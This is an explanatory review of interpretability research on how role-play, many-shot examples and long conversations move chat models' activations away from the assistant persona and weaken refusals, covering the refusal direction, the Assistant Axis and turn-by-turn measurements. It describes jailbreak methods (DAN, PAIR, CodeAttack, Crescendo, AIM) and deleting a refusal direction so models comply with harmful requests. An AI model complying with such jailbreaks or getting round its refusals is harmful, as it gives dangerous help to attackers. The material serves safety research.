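# How Context Shifts a Language Model's Activations Away from Its Safety-Trained Assistant Persona

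## Activations, refusal training and the claim to be tested

A chat model is a language model trained to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, and to refuse requests for harmful help. It may refuse a request that a user sends alone but answer it fully when the request follows a role-play instruction, dozens of harmful examples or a long conversation. A prompt that gets around a refusal this way is called a jailbreak. Researchers who can observe a model's internal numbers while it runs have proposed that the earlier text moves those numbers away from the values they take when the model acts as its usual assistant, and that this movement weakens refusals.

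### Activations and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The list passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream, and a token's activation at a given layer is the list's values at that layer.

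Each layer adds to a token's list in two steps. Attention first brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each token's list separately. If x is the token's list, the layer computes y = x + attention(x and all earlier lists) and passes on y + MLP(y).

A question has the same tokens whether it opens a conversation or arrives as the fortieth message, but its activations differ because attention mixes in information from the earlier messages. Context therefore moves activations in every language model by design, so an interesting claim has to state the direction in which it moves them.

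A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. Researchers most often find one by taking a difference of means. They collect two sets of prompts that differ in the property, record each prompt's activation at the same layer and token position, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 3) while harmless ones averaged (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is (0.8, 0.6). An activation's projection on this direction is its dot product with the unit vector. A harmful request at (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, which is much closer to the harmful average's projection of 5.8 than to the harmless average's 0.8.

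If a long context placed before the request moves the activation to (0, 3), the projection drops to 1.8, near the harmless end. If another context moves it to (6, 0) instead, the projection stays at 4.8, because the move is at right angles to the direction. The second move is longer, at 5 units compared with about 3.2, so distance alone is a poor guide to how much the projection changes.

Some researchers divide the projection by the activation's length, which gives the cosine similarity (0.96 for the request at (3, 4)). *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses this measure to study refusals on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge.

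Five tools recur in this research, and they differ in what they can prove:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most, so that a researcher can plot thousands of dimensions on two axes. It shows correlation only, and the widest spread may have nothing to do with refusal.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from activations. This is correlation too: a good probe proves that the information is there, and leaves open whether the model uses it.
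- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to activations while the model runs. Adding two units in the example turns (3, 4) into (4.6, 5.2). It tests cause, though a hard push can create states that no real text would produce.
- Projection removal deletes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. In the example (3, 4) becomes (−0.84, 1.12), whose projection is zero. It tests cause: if the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component.
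- State replacement copies an activation from one run into the same place in another run. It also tests cause, and because the copied state came from real text, it is usually less artificial than a steered one.

### How a model learns to be an assistant and to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, and a model that does this well can continue the speech of almost any character. Post-training then narrows the model to one character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods. Developers fine-tune the model on carefully chosen example conversations, use reinforcement learning to favor answers that a second model, trained on people's judgments, scores highly, and train the model to follow a written specification.

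*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as selection, in which pre-training supplies many characters and post-training elicits and refines one of them. This account is probably incomplete. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up arbitrary quirks from them, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. It seems unlikely that pre-training had already supplied a character with those habits.

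Language models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training. The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from each training stage of its open model family, OLMo 3, so refusal can be compared across stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, using another model to judge the answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, compared with 3.0% for the model after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% for the finished Instruct model.

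An untuned model often fails to give any usable answer, so the first figure can't be read as a 61% refusal rate. Still, nearly all of the improvement came from the first stage of training, where the model learns from example conversations. Later preference training, which shows the model pairs of better and worse answers, made the rate worse, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of that change.

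Writers often say that this training uses short exchanges. The published recipe for OLMo 3 supports this, as far as it can be checked. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe, which has about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. Three safety sets of 10,957, 49,373 and 49,965 examples make up a little over 5% of the total. The 49,373-example set draws on the training data of *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation tool, and that data consists of single prompts and prompt–response pairs.

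Smaller safety-tuning experiments can use even terser training data. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for multi-turn safety, trains on 400 single-turn requests, and the median refusal is 14 words long. It explicitly assumes that the training carries over to longer chats, which the data do not ensure.

Multi-turn safety data do exist, though. *TRACE* (2026), a different paper with the same acronym, is about evaluating multi-turn attacks. It describes a public set of 30,000 multi-turn jailbreak conversations and another of 11,200 multi-turn preference pairs. Other researchers had used each set to harden Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

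Companies with closed models publish much less about their training mix. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges", but did not connect this to the contents of its training data. By the following May, the company was training for risk that builds up over a conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm cases and 16% for harm to others. It is therefore fair to describe the open recipe as "largely short exchanges", but we can only guess whether that is true of current commercial models.

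There is some evidence that safety training on single turns leaves a gap in multi-turn conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. One 3-billion-parameter model trained for safety on single-turn data scored 73.20 for safety on single-turn tests and 26.94 on multi-turn ones. Such a drop would be expected if the training did not generalize to multi-turn conversations. But a multi-turn test also gives the attacker more attempts per conversation, which could lower the score on its own.

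### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each set, and subtracted one mean from the other. They did this at each layer and each assistant-start token (the chat-template tokens between the user's request and the answer), which gave many candidate directions per model. They then used separate validation prompts to pick one that suppressed refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise disturbed the model little.

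They repeated the procedure on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they used projection removal to delete the direction from the residual stream, at all layers and all tokens, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. Steering the models by adding the same direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Together, these results show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

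Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof for such a direction, and they allowed that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their two sets of prompts differed in harmfulness, and the model's decision to refuse or answer followed from that difference. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasted prompts that the model had refused with prompts that it had answered, which comes closer to the decision itself. "Refusal directions" from different papers need not be the same vector, even in the same model.

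Later work has found more than one direction linked to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds, including refusals over safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a geometrically distinct direction for each. Steering along any of these directions, however, gave roughly the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cone-shaped sets of directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, which they read at the end of the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, which they read at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing but the harmfulness signal remained.

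Given that last result, a prompt could either keep the model from recognizing harm or leave that recognition intact but stop it from leading to refusal. These two effects would look different inside the model and might need different remedies. The basic 2024 experiment used single instructions with no preceding conversation, so it showed what can switch refusal off, but not that role-play or a long chat does so.

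### Three kinds of context

Role-play prompts ask the model to speak as someone else, or set the request inside a story. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes such jailbreaks as a failure of invariance, because the harmful intent is the same as in the plain request and only the wording around it has changed.

In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once, with question-and-answer pairs whose answers are harmful, and then asks the real question. The attacker gives the model a pattern to continue and doesn't need to ask it to play a character. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that the attack tends to get stronger as the number of examples grows.

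The remaining kind is the long conversation. An attacker can start with something mild and go a little further each turn until the harmful request looks like a small next step. Crescendo is the best-studied method of this type. Lu and colleagues found that users with no hostile intent also moved models away from the default assistant when they were in emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. They measured this shift on the Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from role-played characters to the assistant.

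These contexts look quite different. One changes who is speaking, another gives example answers, and a long chat can gradually do either or both. A single mechanism behind all of them would be an interesting finding, but it isn't a safe starting assumption.

### The claim in three parts

The claim that context shifts a model away from its safety-trained assistant persona, and that this weakens refusals, contains three claims that can be true or false separately.

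As the worked example showed, it is trivially true that context moves a model's activations. The claim to be tested is therefore that a context moves them along a named direction, and farther than a harmless context of the same length would. Measuring the movement without that comparison gives weak evidence.

The claim to be tested is that this movement causes refusals to fail. Measuring activations isn't enough to test it, because a context might shift an activation and weaken refusal by separate routes. The test requires intervening on the model. If the claim is right, holding the activation in place while the harmful context stays in the prompt should restore refusals, and moving the activation by the same amount without that context should weaken them. Either result alone leaves room for doubt. For example, a strong enough push towards refusal might restore refusals regardless of what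 had weakened them.

The activations move away from the assistant persona before the model first complies with a harmful request. A monitor depends on this early movement, because a projection that drops only on the turn when the model complies gives no warning. The useful measure is lead time, the number of turns between the alarm and the first compliance, and it has to be weighed against false alarms in long conversations where nothing goes wrong.

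This last claim does not depend on the one about cause. The movement could be a useful warning of the failure without causing it. It could also cause the failure but come too late to serve as a warning, if it all happened when the model read the final request.

All three claims describe movement away from somewhere, which might be called the region where refusals were trained. Chen and colleagues write of a "safety-aligned region", and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards a region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" them to it. Such a region is a hypothesis about geometry, and no one has observed its edge as directly as one can observe a projection.

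To find the boundary of the region that refusal training covers, researchers would have to run the actual refusal-training examples through a model, mark where the activations fall, and show that refusals hold inside the marked area and fail just outside it. Chen and colleagues instead fitted two axes to harmful and benign prompts from standard benchmarks and plotted other prompts on those axes. Two clusters on such a plot are compatible with a sharp boundary, a gradual change, or differences in the thousands of dimensions that the plot leaves out.

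### Where studies read

A model produces an activation for every token at every layer, and researchers have to choose which ones to look at. They choose differently.

| Study | Tokens read | What defines the direction or axes |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Assistant-start tokens | Harmful minus harmless instructions |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Last prompt token in Qwen3-8B, fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B | Refused minus answered prompts |
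| Chen and colleagues | Final token of the prompt | PCA on separate harmful and benign prompts |
| Lu and colleagues | Average over all tokens of the response, at a middle layer | Default assistant minus role-played characters |

Measuring one signal instead of the other can reverse the result. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal signals separately, first while the model read the prompt and then while it wrote the response. During the prompt, a well-known role-play jailbreak called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. With PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, the harmfulness signal turned negative while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both.

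During the response, the harmfulness and refusal signals under DAN and PAIR were strong again, close to those for ordinary harmful text. For DAN, refusal therefore looks switched off in the prompt tokens but strongly active in the response, even though the model complies. *HARC* proposes that the refusal signal in the response comes too late to stop the model from complying.

Measurements from different token positions therefore can't be compared directly, and a fall in projection at the assistant-start tokens in one paper neither confirms nor contradicts a fall over the response in another. Measurements over the response are also harder to interpret because they come from text the model has already begun to write. If the answer is a villain's monologue, its activations will differ from the assistant's whether or not they had shifted before the first word.

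## How the Assistant Axis was found

Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis by having three chat models play hundreds of characters and comparing the activations with those from the models' ordinary answers. They wanted to know where the default assistant sits among all the characters a model can play. The models were Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta (the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions). All three have open weights, so outside researchers can record and change their activations.

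### Building the map

The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to write a list of 275 roles. Some are jobs, such as consultant or bartender, some are personality types, such as fool or zealot, and quite a few aren't human, such as ghost, leviathan or hive. For each role, Claude wrote five system prompts, instructions that come before the user's first message. It also wrote 240 questions to ask every role. One asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because a sharp-tongued character and a diplomatic one should answer it differently.

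Each model answered every question in each role under each of the role's five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role and 330,000 across all roles. Each model also gave 1,200 responses as the default assistant, answering every question once with no system prompt and four times with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself".

A model told to be a pirate may decline, or may offer pirate facts while still calling itself an AI, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judge each response. It counted a response as fully role-playing if the model took on the character and never mentioned being an AI, and as somewhat role-playing if the model showed some of the character's attributes but still called itself an AI. The researchers discarded the rest. They grouped each role's full and partial responses separately, as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot" for example, and required at least ten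 responses in each group.

They then recorded the residual stream at the middle layer, after the MLP step, at every token of each response, and averaged over all the tokens and responses in a group to get a role vector. Since every role answered the same questions, averaging should remove most of the questions' effect and leave the character's. It can't remove the questions' effect completely, because the judge discarded different responses for different roles.

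This procedure gave 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. The researchers subtracted the average role vector from each one and ran PCA on the results.

### The shape of persona space

Lu and colleagues call the space spanned by the resulting components "persona space". Explaining 70% of the variance among role vectors took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama, all small numbers compared with the thousands of dimensions in these models' activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about what counts as an individual in a language model, concludes from such results that the catalogue of characters is "surface variation on a handful of dimensions". That is fair for Gemma but overstated for Llama, where nineteen components leave 30% of the variance unexplained.

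Different models don't share coordinates, so the researchers couldn't directly compare a component from Gemma with one from Llama. Instead, they calculated each component's cosine similarity with every role vector, then correlated the resulting lists between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. In Llama, this component runs from ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard to interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The other two models show a similar pattern, with bohemians and tricksters at one end and analysts and examiners at the other.

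Only the first component is clearly shared by all three models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective characters (swarm, hive) to individual ones (teenager, amateur), and the two models' lists correlate at 0.89. Gemma's second component correlates with theirs at less than 0.61, and its third has almost nothing in common with theirs.

Lu and colleagues then projected the default assistant's average activation onto the principal components, scaling each component so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. On the first component the assistant was 0.03 from one end, while on the next nine it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. PCA had used only the role vectors, so nothing in the method forced the assistant to the edge. This is the best evidence that similarity to the assistant is a main way characters differ inside these models.

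The partial role-play groups weaken that evidence a little. Llama had 377 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 102 of them came from responses in which the model still called itself an AI. The minimum is 173 for Gemma and 188 for Qwen. Including this many partly assistant-like vectors probably produces a strong contrast between assistant-like and other characters, which may explain some of the first component's prominence.

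The researchers also built a second map from character traits, which was similar to the first. They prompted the models to show or suppress each of 240 traits and took the difference in activations. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama. Traits that developers want in an assistant, such as calm and conscientious, lay at one end of the first component, and flippant, mercurial and bitter lay at the other.

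### From the first component to a contrast vector

The Assistant Axis itself does not come from PCA. Lu and colleagues took the default assistant's mean activation and subtracted the mean of the fully role-playing vectors. If d is the default mean and r₁ to rₙ are those role vectors, the axis at a given layer is

a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

and a higher projection on a means a more assistant-like activation. They computed one such vector for every layer. At the middle layer its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, and it was above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the resemblance is real, but the two vectors aren't interchangeable.

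Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because the first principal component may not have the same meaning in another model. For example, in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release in the same family as one of their three main models, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the others, and the default assistant was not at either end.

A difference of means can't fail in this way, because subtracting the average character from the assistant always gives a direction with the assistant on the positive side, even in a model where that difference is minor. The contrast vector is therefore easier to reproduce, but finding one in a new model is weak evidence of how that model organizes its characters. The claim that the axis is the main direction of variation depends on the PCA result, which held in three of the four chat models. Lu and colleagues' abstract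 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, no longer calls the axis the leading component of persona space, though it is also shorter than the earlier abstract.

### Traces of the axis before assistant training

If post-training created the axis, a base model, which has only been pre-trained, shouldn't have it. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

For Gemma 2 27B, the researchers fed the chat model's role-play responses to the base model, recorded its activations, and repeated the rest of the procedure. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default assistant again projected to one end of the first component. Individual role vectors matched at above 0.99. However, the base model was reading text that the chat model had written, and two related models should have similar activations when they process the same words.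 The experiment shows that pre-training is enough for a model to distinguish a bard's prose from a consultant's along nearly the same directions as the chat model, but not whether the base model would use those directions when writing its own text.

The other test examined how the Assistant Axis affects what base models write. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it at different strengths to the activations of the base versions. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the start of a sentence to complete, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions for each opening at each strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

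Steering towards the assistant end made the base models describe themselves more often as people in supportive or professional work, such as therapists and consultants, and much less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind and helpful. Gemma mentioned fewer energetic or anxious traits, and Llama mentioned fewer creative or curious ones.

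Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. Anthropic, where three of them work, likewise links the axis to "helpful, professional human archetypes" in its summary for general readers. The result fits Marks and colleagues' proposal that post-training selects and refines a character learned in pre-training.

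This result is weaker evidence that the base model already had an assistant region, because the researchers took the direction from the chat model, and many directions might have a sensible effect in the base model. If they are right about the axis's origin, though, a context that pulls a model towards the far end of the axis, where the bard and the hermit are, would be drawing on characters the model learned before its developers taught it to refuse anything.

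### One axis per language

The map above is for English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They drew 30 roles and 50 questions at random from the original lists and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translate them. They then followed the original procedure, using only fully role-played responses.

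They first checked that the smaller sample was good enough. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, and two independent English runs of their own had a similarity of 0.969 to each other. The contrast vector is therefore not sensitive to the choice of roles from the original list.

Across the 30 other languages, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Similarity tended to be higher for languages with more available text, which the researchers estimated from each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They classified languages with more than 1% of pages as high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource.

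| Measure from Yoo and colleagues | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, not counting English | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean cosine similarity with the English axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Share of role-play responses that fully played the role | 82% | 68% | 38% |
| Projection, using a differently built persona vector | 47.0 | 37.0 | 20.3 |
| Distance from default to harmful jailbroken responses, as a share of activation length | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.057 |

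Noise explains little of the gap between the Swahili and English axes. The Swahili axis is harder to estimate, and two independent runs had a similarity of only 0.886. But if noise were the only difference, the Swahili and English axes would still have a similarity of about 0.93, far above the measured 0.378. The trend also held when the researchers removed the judge's filter, and when they controlled for how closely a language's vocabulary resembles English. Tokenization may explain part of the gap. Models split text in rare languages into more and shorter tokens, and this still predicted lower similarity after the researchers controlled for the amount of web text.

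Yoo and colleagues also projected each language's default state onto the English axis. Languages with fewer web pages tended to have default states nearer the role-playing end, with a correlation of 0.831. Lu and colleagues had set a floor on the English axis for activation capping, which raises any projection below it. The English default state was above that floor, but those of all 30 other languages were below it. The projections in the table use a different vector, which contrasts the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis, and they put the languages in the same order.

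The researchers suggest that in low-resource languages the assistant starts closer to the role-playing end of the axis, so a smaller shift is enough to move it out of its persona. This would fit the known weakness of safety training in those languages. They tested the idea with AIM, a role-play jailbreak, by measuring how far the harmful responses were from each language's default state. The distance was shorter in low-resource languages, but the comparison covered only eight languages, and the confidence intervals for the high- and low-resource groups overlap slightly.

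Low-resource defaults may not be close to role-playing. A Swahili response may project low on the English axis because that axis measures Swahili badly, since the two languages' axes have so little in common. And if low-resource defaults were close to role-playing, one would expect the model to slip into roles easily in those languages, but it fully played the role in only 38% of responses, compared with 82% in high-resource languages. The lower figure might be due to the judge evaluating Burmese less accurately than French, and no native speaker checked the translations.

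Chinese was an exception, even though it is a high-resource language and Qwen's developer is Chinese. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 with the English axis. Its similarity with the other non-English axes averaged 0.509, while those axes averaged 0.785 among themselves. The Chinese axis was also the longest, so the default assistant and the role-played characters were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues speculate that the Chinese assistant has an extra component of rule-following, because Qwen models decline to answer or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese.

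They repeated the main measurements on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and found the same trends, though these were weaker in Llama. A projection on the English axis can fall because a conversation changed language, so a drop does not by itself show that context has moved the model away from its assistant persona.

### What the map leaves out

Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 assistant responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. A context could weaken refusals by changing this unexplained part without moving activations along the axis. The explained part doesn't reflect persona alone, since a change of topic can also move activations along these directions.

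The choice of roles matters as much. A language model helped write the original list, which includes many roles like ghost and oracle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used a different list, of social roles on five levels from micro to macro. In the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama, the first component explained 52.6% and 42.5% of the variance, and it was almost identical to the direction from micro to macro roles. The default assistant was near level three in Qwen and level four in Llama, rather than at an extreme. Both results can be correct for their own roles, but "the main axis of persona" then means the main axis of a particular list, and whether the assistant is at an extreme depends on the other roles in that list.

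The axis may also measure writing style, because the role vectors are averages over the text each character produced, and bards write differently from consultants. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some reassurance about persona directions in general. It compared the set of directions that persona contrasts share across subject areas with a matching set for style, and about 82% of the persona set lay outside the style set. The overlap was still over a hundred times what chance would give. The experiment did not use the Assistant Axis, so how much of that axis is style is still unknown.

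Lu and colleagues say their assumption of a linear assistant direction is "likely flawed". *PersonaManifold* (2026) analyzes about 2,000 personas in three models and finds that persona representations lie on a curved surface, where distances depend on direction. Moving between two personas along the surface gave more coherent intermediate characters than moving in a straight line. If this is correct, equal steps in character need not be equal steps along the Assistant Axis, and two very different characters can have the same projection. In the original map, for example, the angel and the demon lie at a similar distance from the assistant.

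Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, raise a different problem: role-playing may not be the opposite of being the assistant. They had Gemma-3-4B write short stories and answer emotional messages, both as the default assistant and as four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog). They then used sparse autoencoders to compare which features were active across 42,500 samples at three layers. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, many of which match a recognizable idea.

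After filtering, the assistant and the role-played characters had 30, 44 and 24 features in common at the early, middle and late layers. The assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. Amplifying a few features made the model behave more like the assistant. For instance, a character would admit to being an AI. These features were active in role-play at every layer, though less strongly than in ordinary answers, but were absent from stories at the middle and late layers. The researchers conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the assistant and adds its own style and content on top.

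The evidence for this is thin in places. It covers four characters, and only two of the assistant-inducing features remained at the late layer, although the researchers confirmed their key findings on Llama-3.1-8B. If the finding holds up, the far end of the Assistant Axis is a blend of the assistant and various characters, so a low projection wouldn't mean that the assistant was absent. The finding also suggests that a request inside a story could affect a model differently from an instruction to play a character, and Lu and colleagues built their map entirely from such instructions.

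All three of their main models are dense, meaning every token passes through the whole network, and none had reasoning training (they switched off Qwen's thinking mode). Many current products are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, or reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The procedure should run on both, but with a reasoning model, researchers would have to decide whether to count the chain of thought as part of the response, and that choice could change the average a good deal. Lu and colleagues call for reproductions on such models. Yoo and colleagues, who come closest to an independent replication of the axis, used the same three models.

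The limited evidence on reasoning models concerns behavior. *ContextEcho* (2026) scored how far 23 models from 10 organizations departed from their usual assistant manner in long coding sessions. It found strong and weak drift in both reasoning and non-reasoning models, so reasoning training probably doesn't remove the problem. The scores were based on what the models wrote, not on their activations, so they aren't evidence that the models that drifted moved along anything like the Assistant Axis.

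## Measurements taken turn by turn in long conversations

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis from answers to single questions with no prior conversation. To test whether a long conversation moves a model along the axis, they recorded the projection at every turn (one user message and its reply).

### Simulated conversations in four domains

The researchers ran the three models they had already mapped, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without a system prompt. In each conversation, one of three other language models (Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) played the user, so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's habits. A person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

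The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain the researchers wrote five user profiles, such as a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism and turns to the model late at night. Kimi K2 generated 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations per domain for each pairing of a simulated user with a replying model. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns.

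The researchers drew one curve per domain. For each turn, they averaged the activations over all tokens of each reply, then across all conversations that reached that turn, and projected the result onto the axis at a middle layer. They left out turns that fewer than ten conversations reached.

The projection fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the range typical of the assistant. It ended up much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held in all nine pairings. Llama's projection moved furthest in philosophical conversations, while Qwen's was consistently low in both philosophical and therapy-like ones. Gemma's also moved somewhat in writing conversations, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices.

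The coding conversations, which serve as a control, had the same 15-turn limit as the therapy-like ones, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The topic or the user's manner must matter. Nobody in these conversations was trying to get a forbidden answer, so the curves are evidence that activations moved along a named direction, but they don't show whether refusals changed.

Part of the gap between domains may also have been there from the start. With the first principal component in place of the Assistant Axis, the therapy and philosophy curves often fell as the conversation went on, but some began low. Some writing curves began low and then rose. A low starting point reflects the topic's effect on the first reply rather than the effect of a long conversation.

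The simulated users are the main weakness. Their instructions gave the purpose of the role-play as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. They were also instructed to skip politeness, keep messages to about two sentences, and carry on with something related when a thread ran out. Real people don't usually talk to a chatbot with that aim, so the measured fall is probably larger than an ordinary conversation about feelings would cause.

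The same instructions applied to the coding conversations, which stayed near the assistant end, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Their effect may still have depended on the topic, since a simulated user looking for strange behavior has many more ways to prompt it when discussing machine consciousness than when discussing a Python environment. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations may not be fully realistic and suggest repeating the experiment with human users.

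### Position, change and the word "drift"

Lu and colleagues then asked what predicts a reply's position on the axis. For each replying model, they converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the position of the reply to it, depending on the model, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply.

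They also grouped similar messages to see which kinds came before the lowest and highest projections. Low projections followed messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked for writing in a specific voice, or disclosed emotional distress. High projections followed bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions.

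The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. They add that the message depends on the conversation so far.

The two figures alone don't settle this, because two quite different processes could produce them. Suppose first that the model keeps no trace of its earlier position, so that each reply's position depends only on the latest message plus independent noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the positions that two consecutive messages predict. If the relationships are linear, the latest message explains this share of the change:

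(1 − ρ)² R² / (2(1 − ρR²))

With R² at 0.65, the middle of the reported range, this comes to 0.33 if consecutive messages are unrelated and 0.10 if ρ is 0.55, a quite plausible value for two messages from the same conversation. A model with no memory of its position could therefore produce both reported figures.

Now suppose that every emotional message pushes the model a little further from its current position. After ten such messages the total push is large, so the latest message still predicts the position well because it reveals the topic. It predicts the change badly because each push is small compared with the ordinary variation between replies. This process therefore also gives a high figure for position and a low one for change. Researchers could tell the two processes apart by adding the previous reply's position to the regression, or by sending the same message after different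 histories.

Other observations suggest that the movement is fast and easy to reverse. In one conversation, which Lu and colleagues later replayed with activation capping, an opening role-play jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of illegal financial information. Qwen answered the unethical questions that followed. After several ordinary how-to questions, the projection was back in the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of its runs.

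A model's projection onto the refusal direction can also fall quickly. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that during an automated multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the final-layer projection fell from 2.35 to 0.13 after one turn and to roughly zero by the third.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compares the activation at the first token of each answer with the activation at the first token of the previous answer. It finds that carryover between turns is strongest in conversations that test refusal and weakest in those that test hallucination. This suggests that whether a model has just refused affects how it begins its next answer, even if its general manner follows the latest message.

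"Drift" fairly describes the average curves, but it is misleading if it suggests a displacement that builds up and stays, which the regression doesn't show. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes the same finding more neutrally as "context-sensitive movement between persona positions".

Researchers also use "drift" for movement in opposite directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) applies it, as Lu and colleagues do, to a model that gradually leaves the personality its provider specified. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) applies it to a model that gradually leaves a role someone has assigned to it. One proposed cause of the second kind is attention decay, in which the system prompt that sets the role has less influence as the conversation grows. In one study that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reviews, models forgot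 the user's instructions and went back to their default behavior. Drift in this sense is a return to the default assistant, so a claim about drift is unclear unless it specifies the starting point.

### One answer read with more and less history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, kept a piece of text fixed and varied the conversation before it. Two of them had helped devise Crescendo, an escalating attack in which each request builds on the model's earlier answers.

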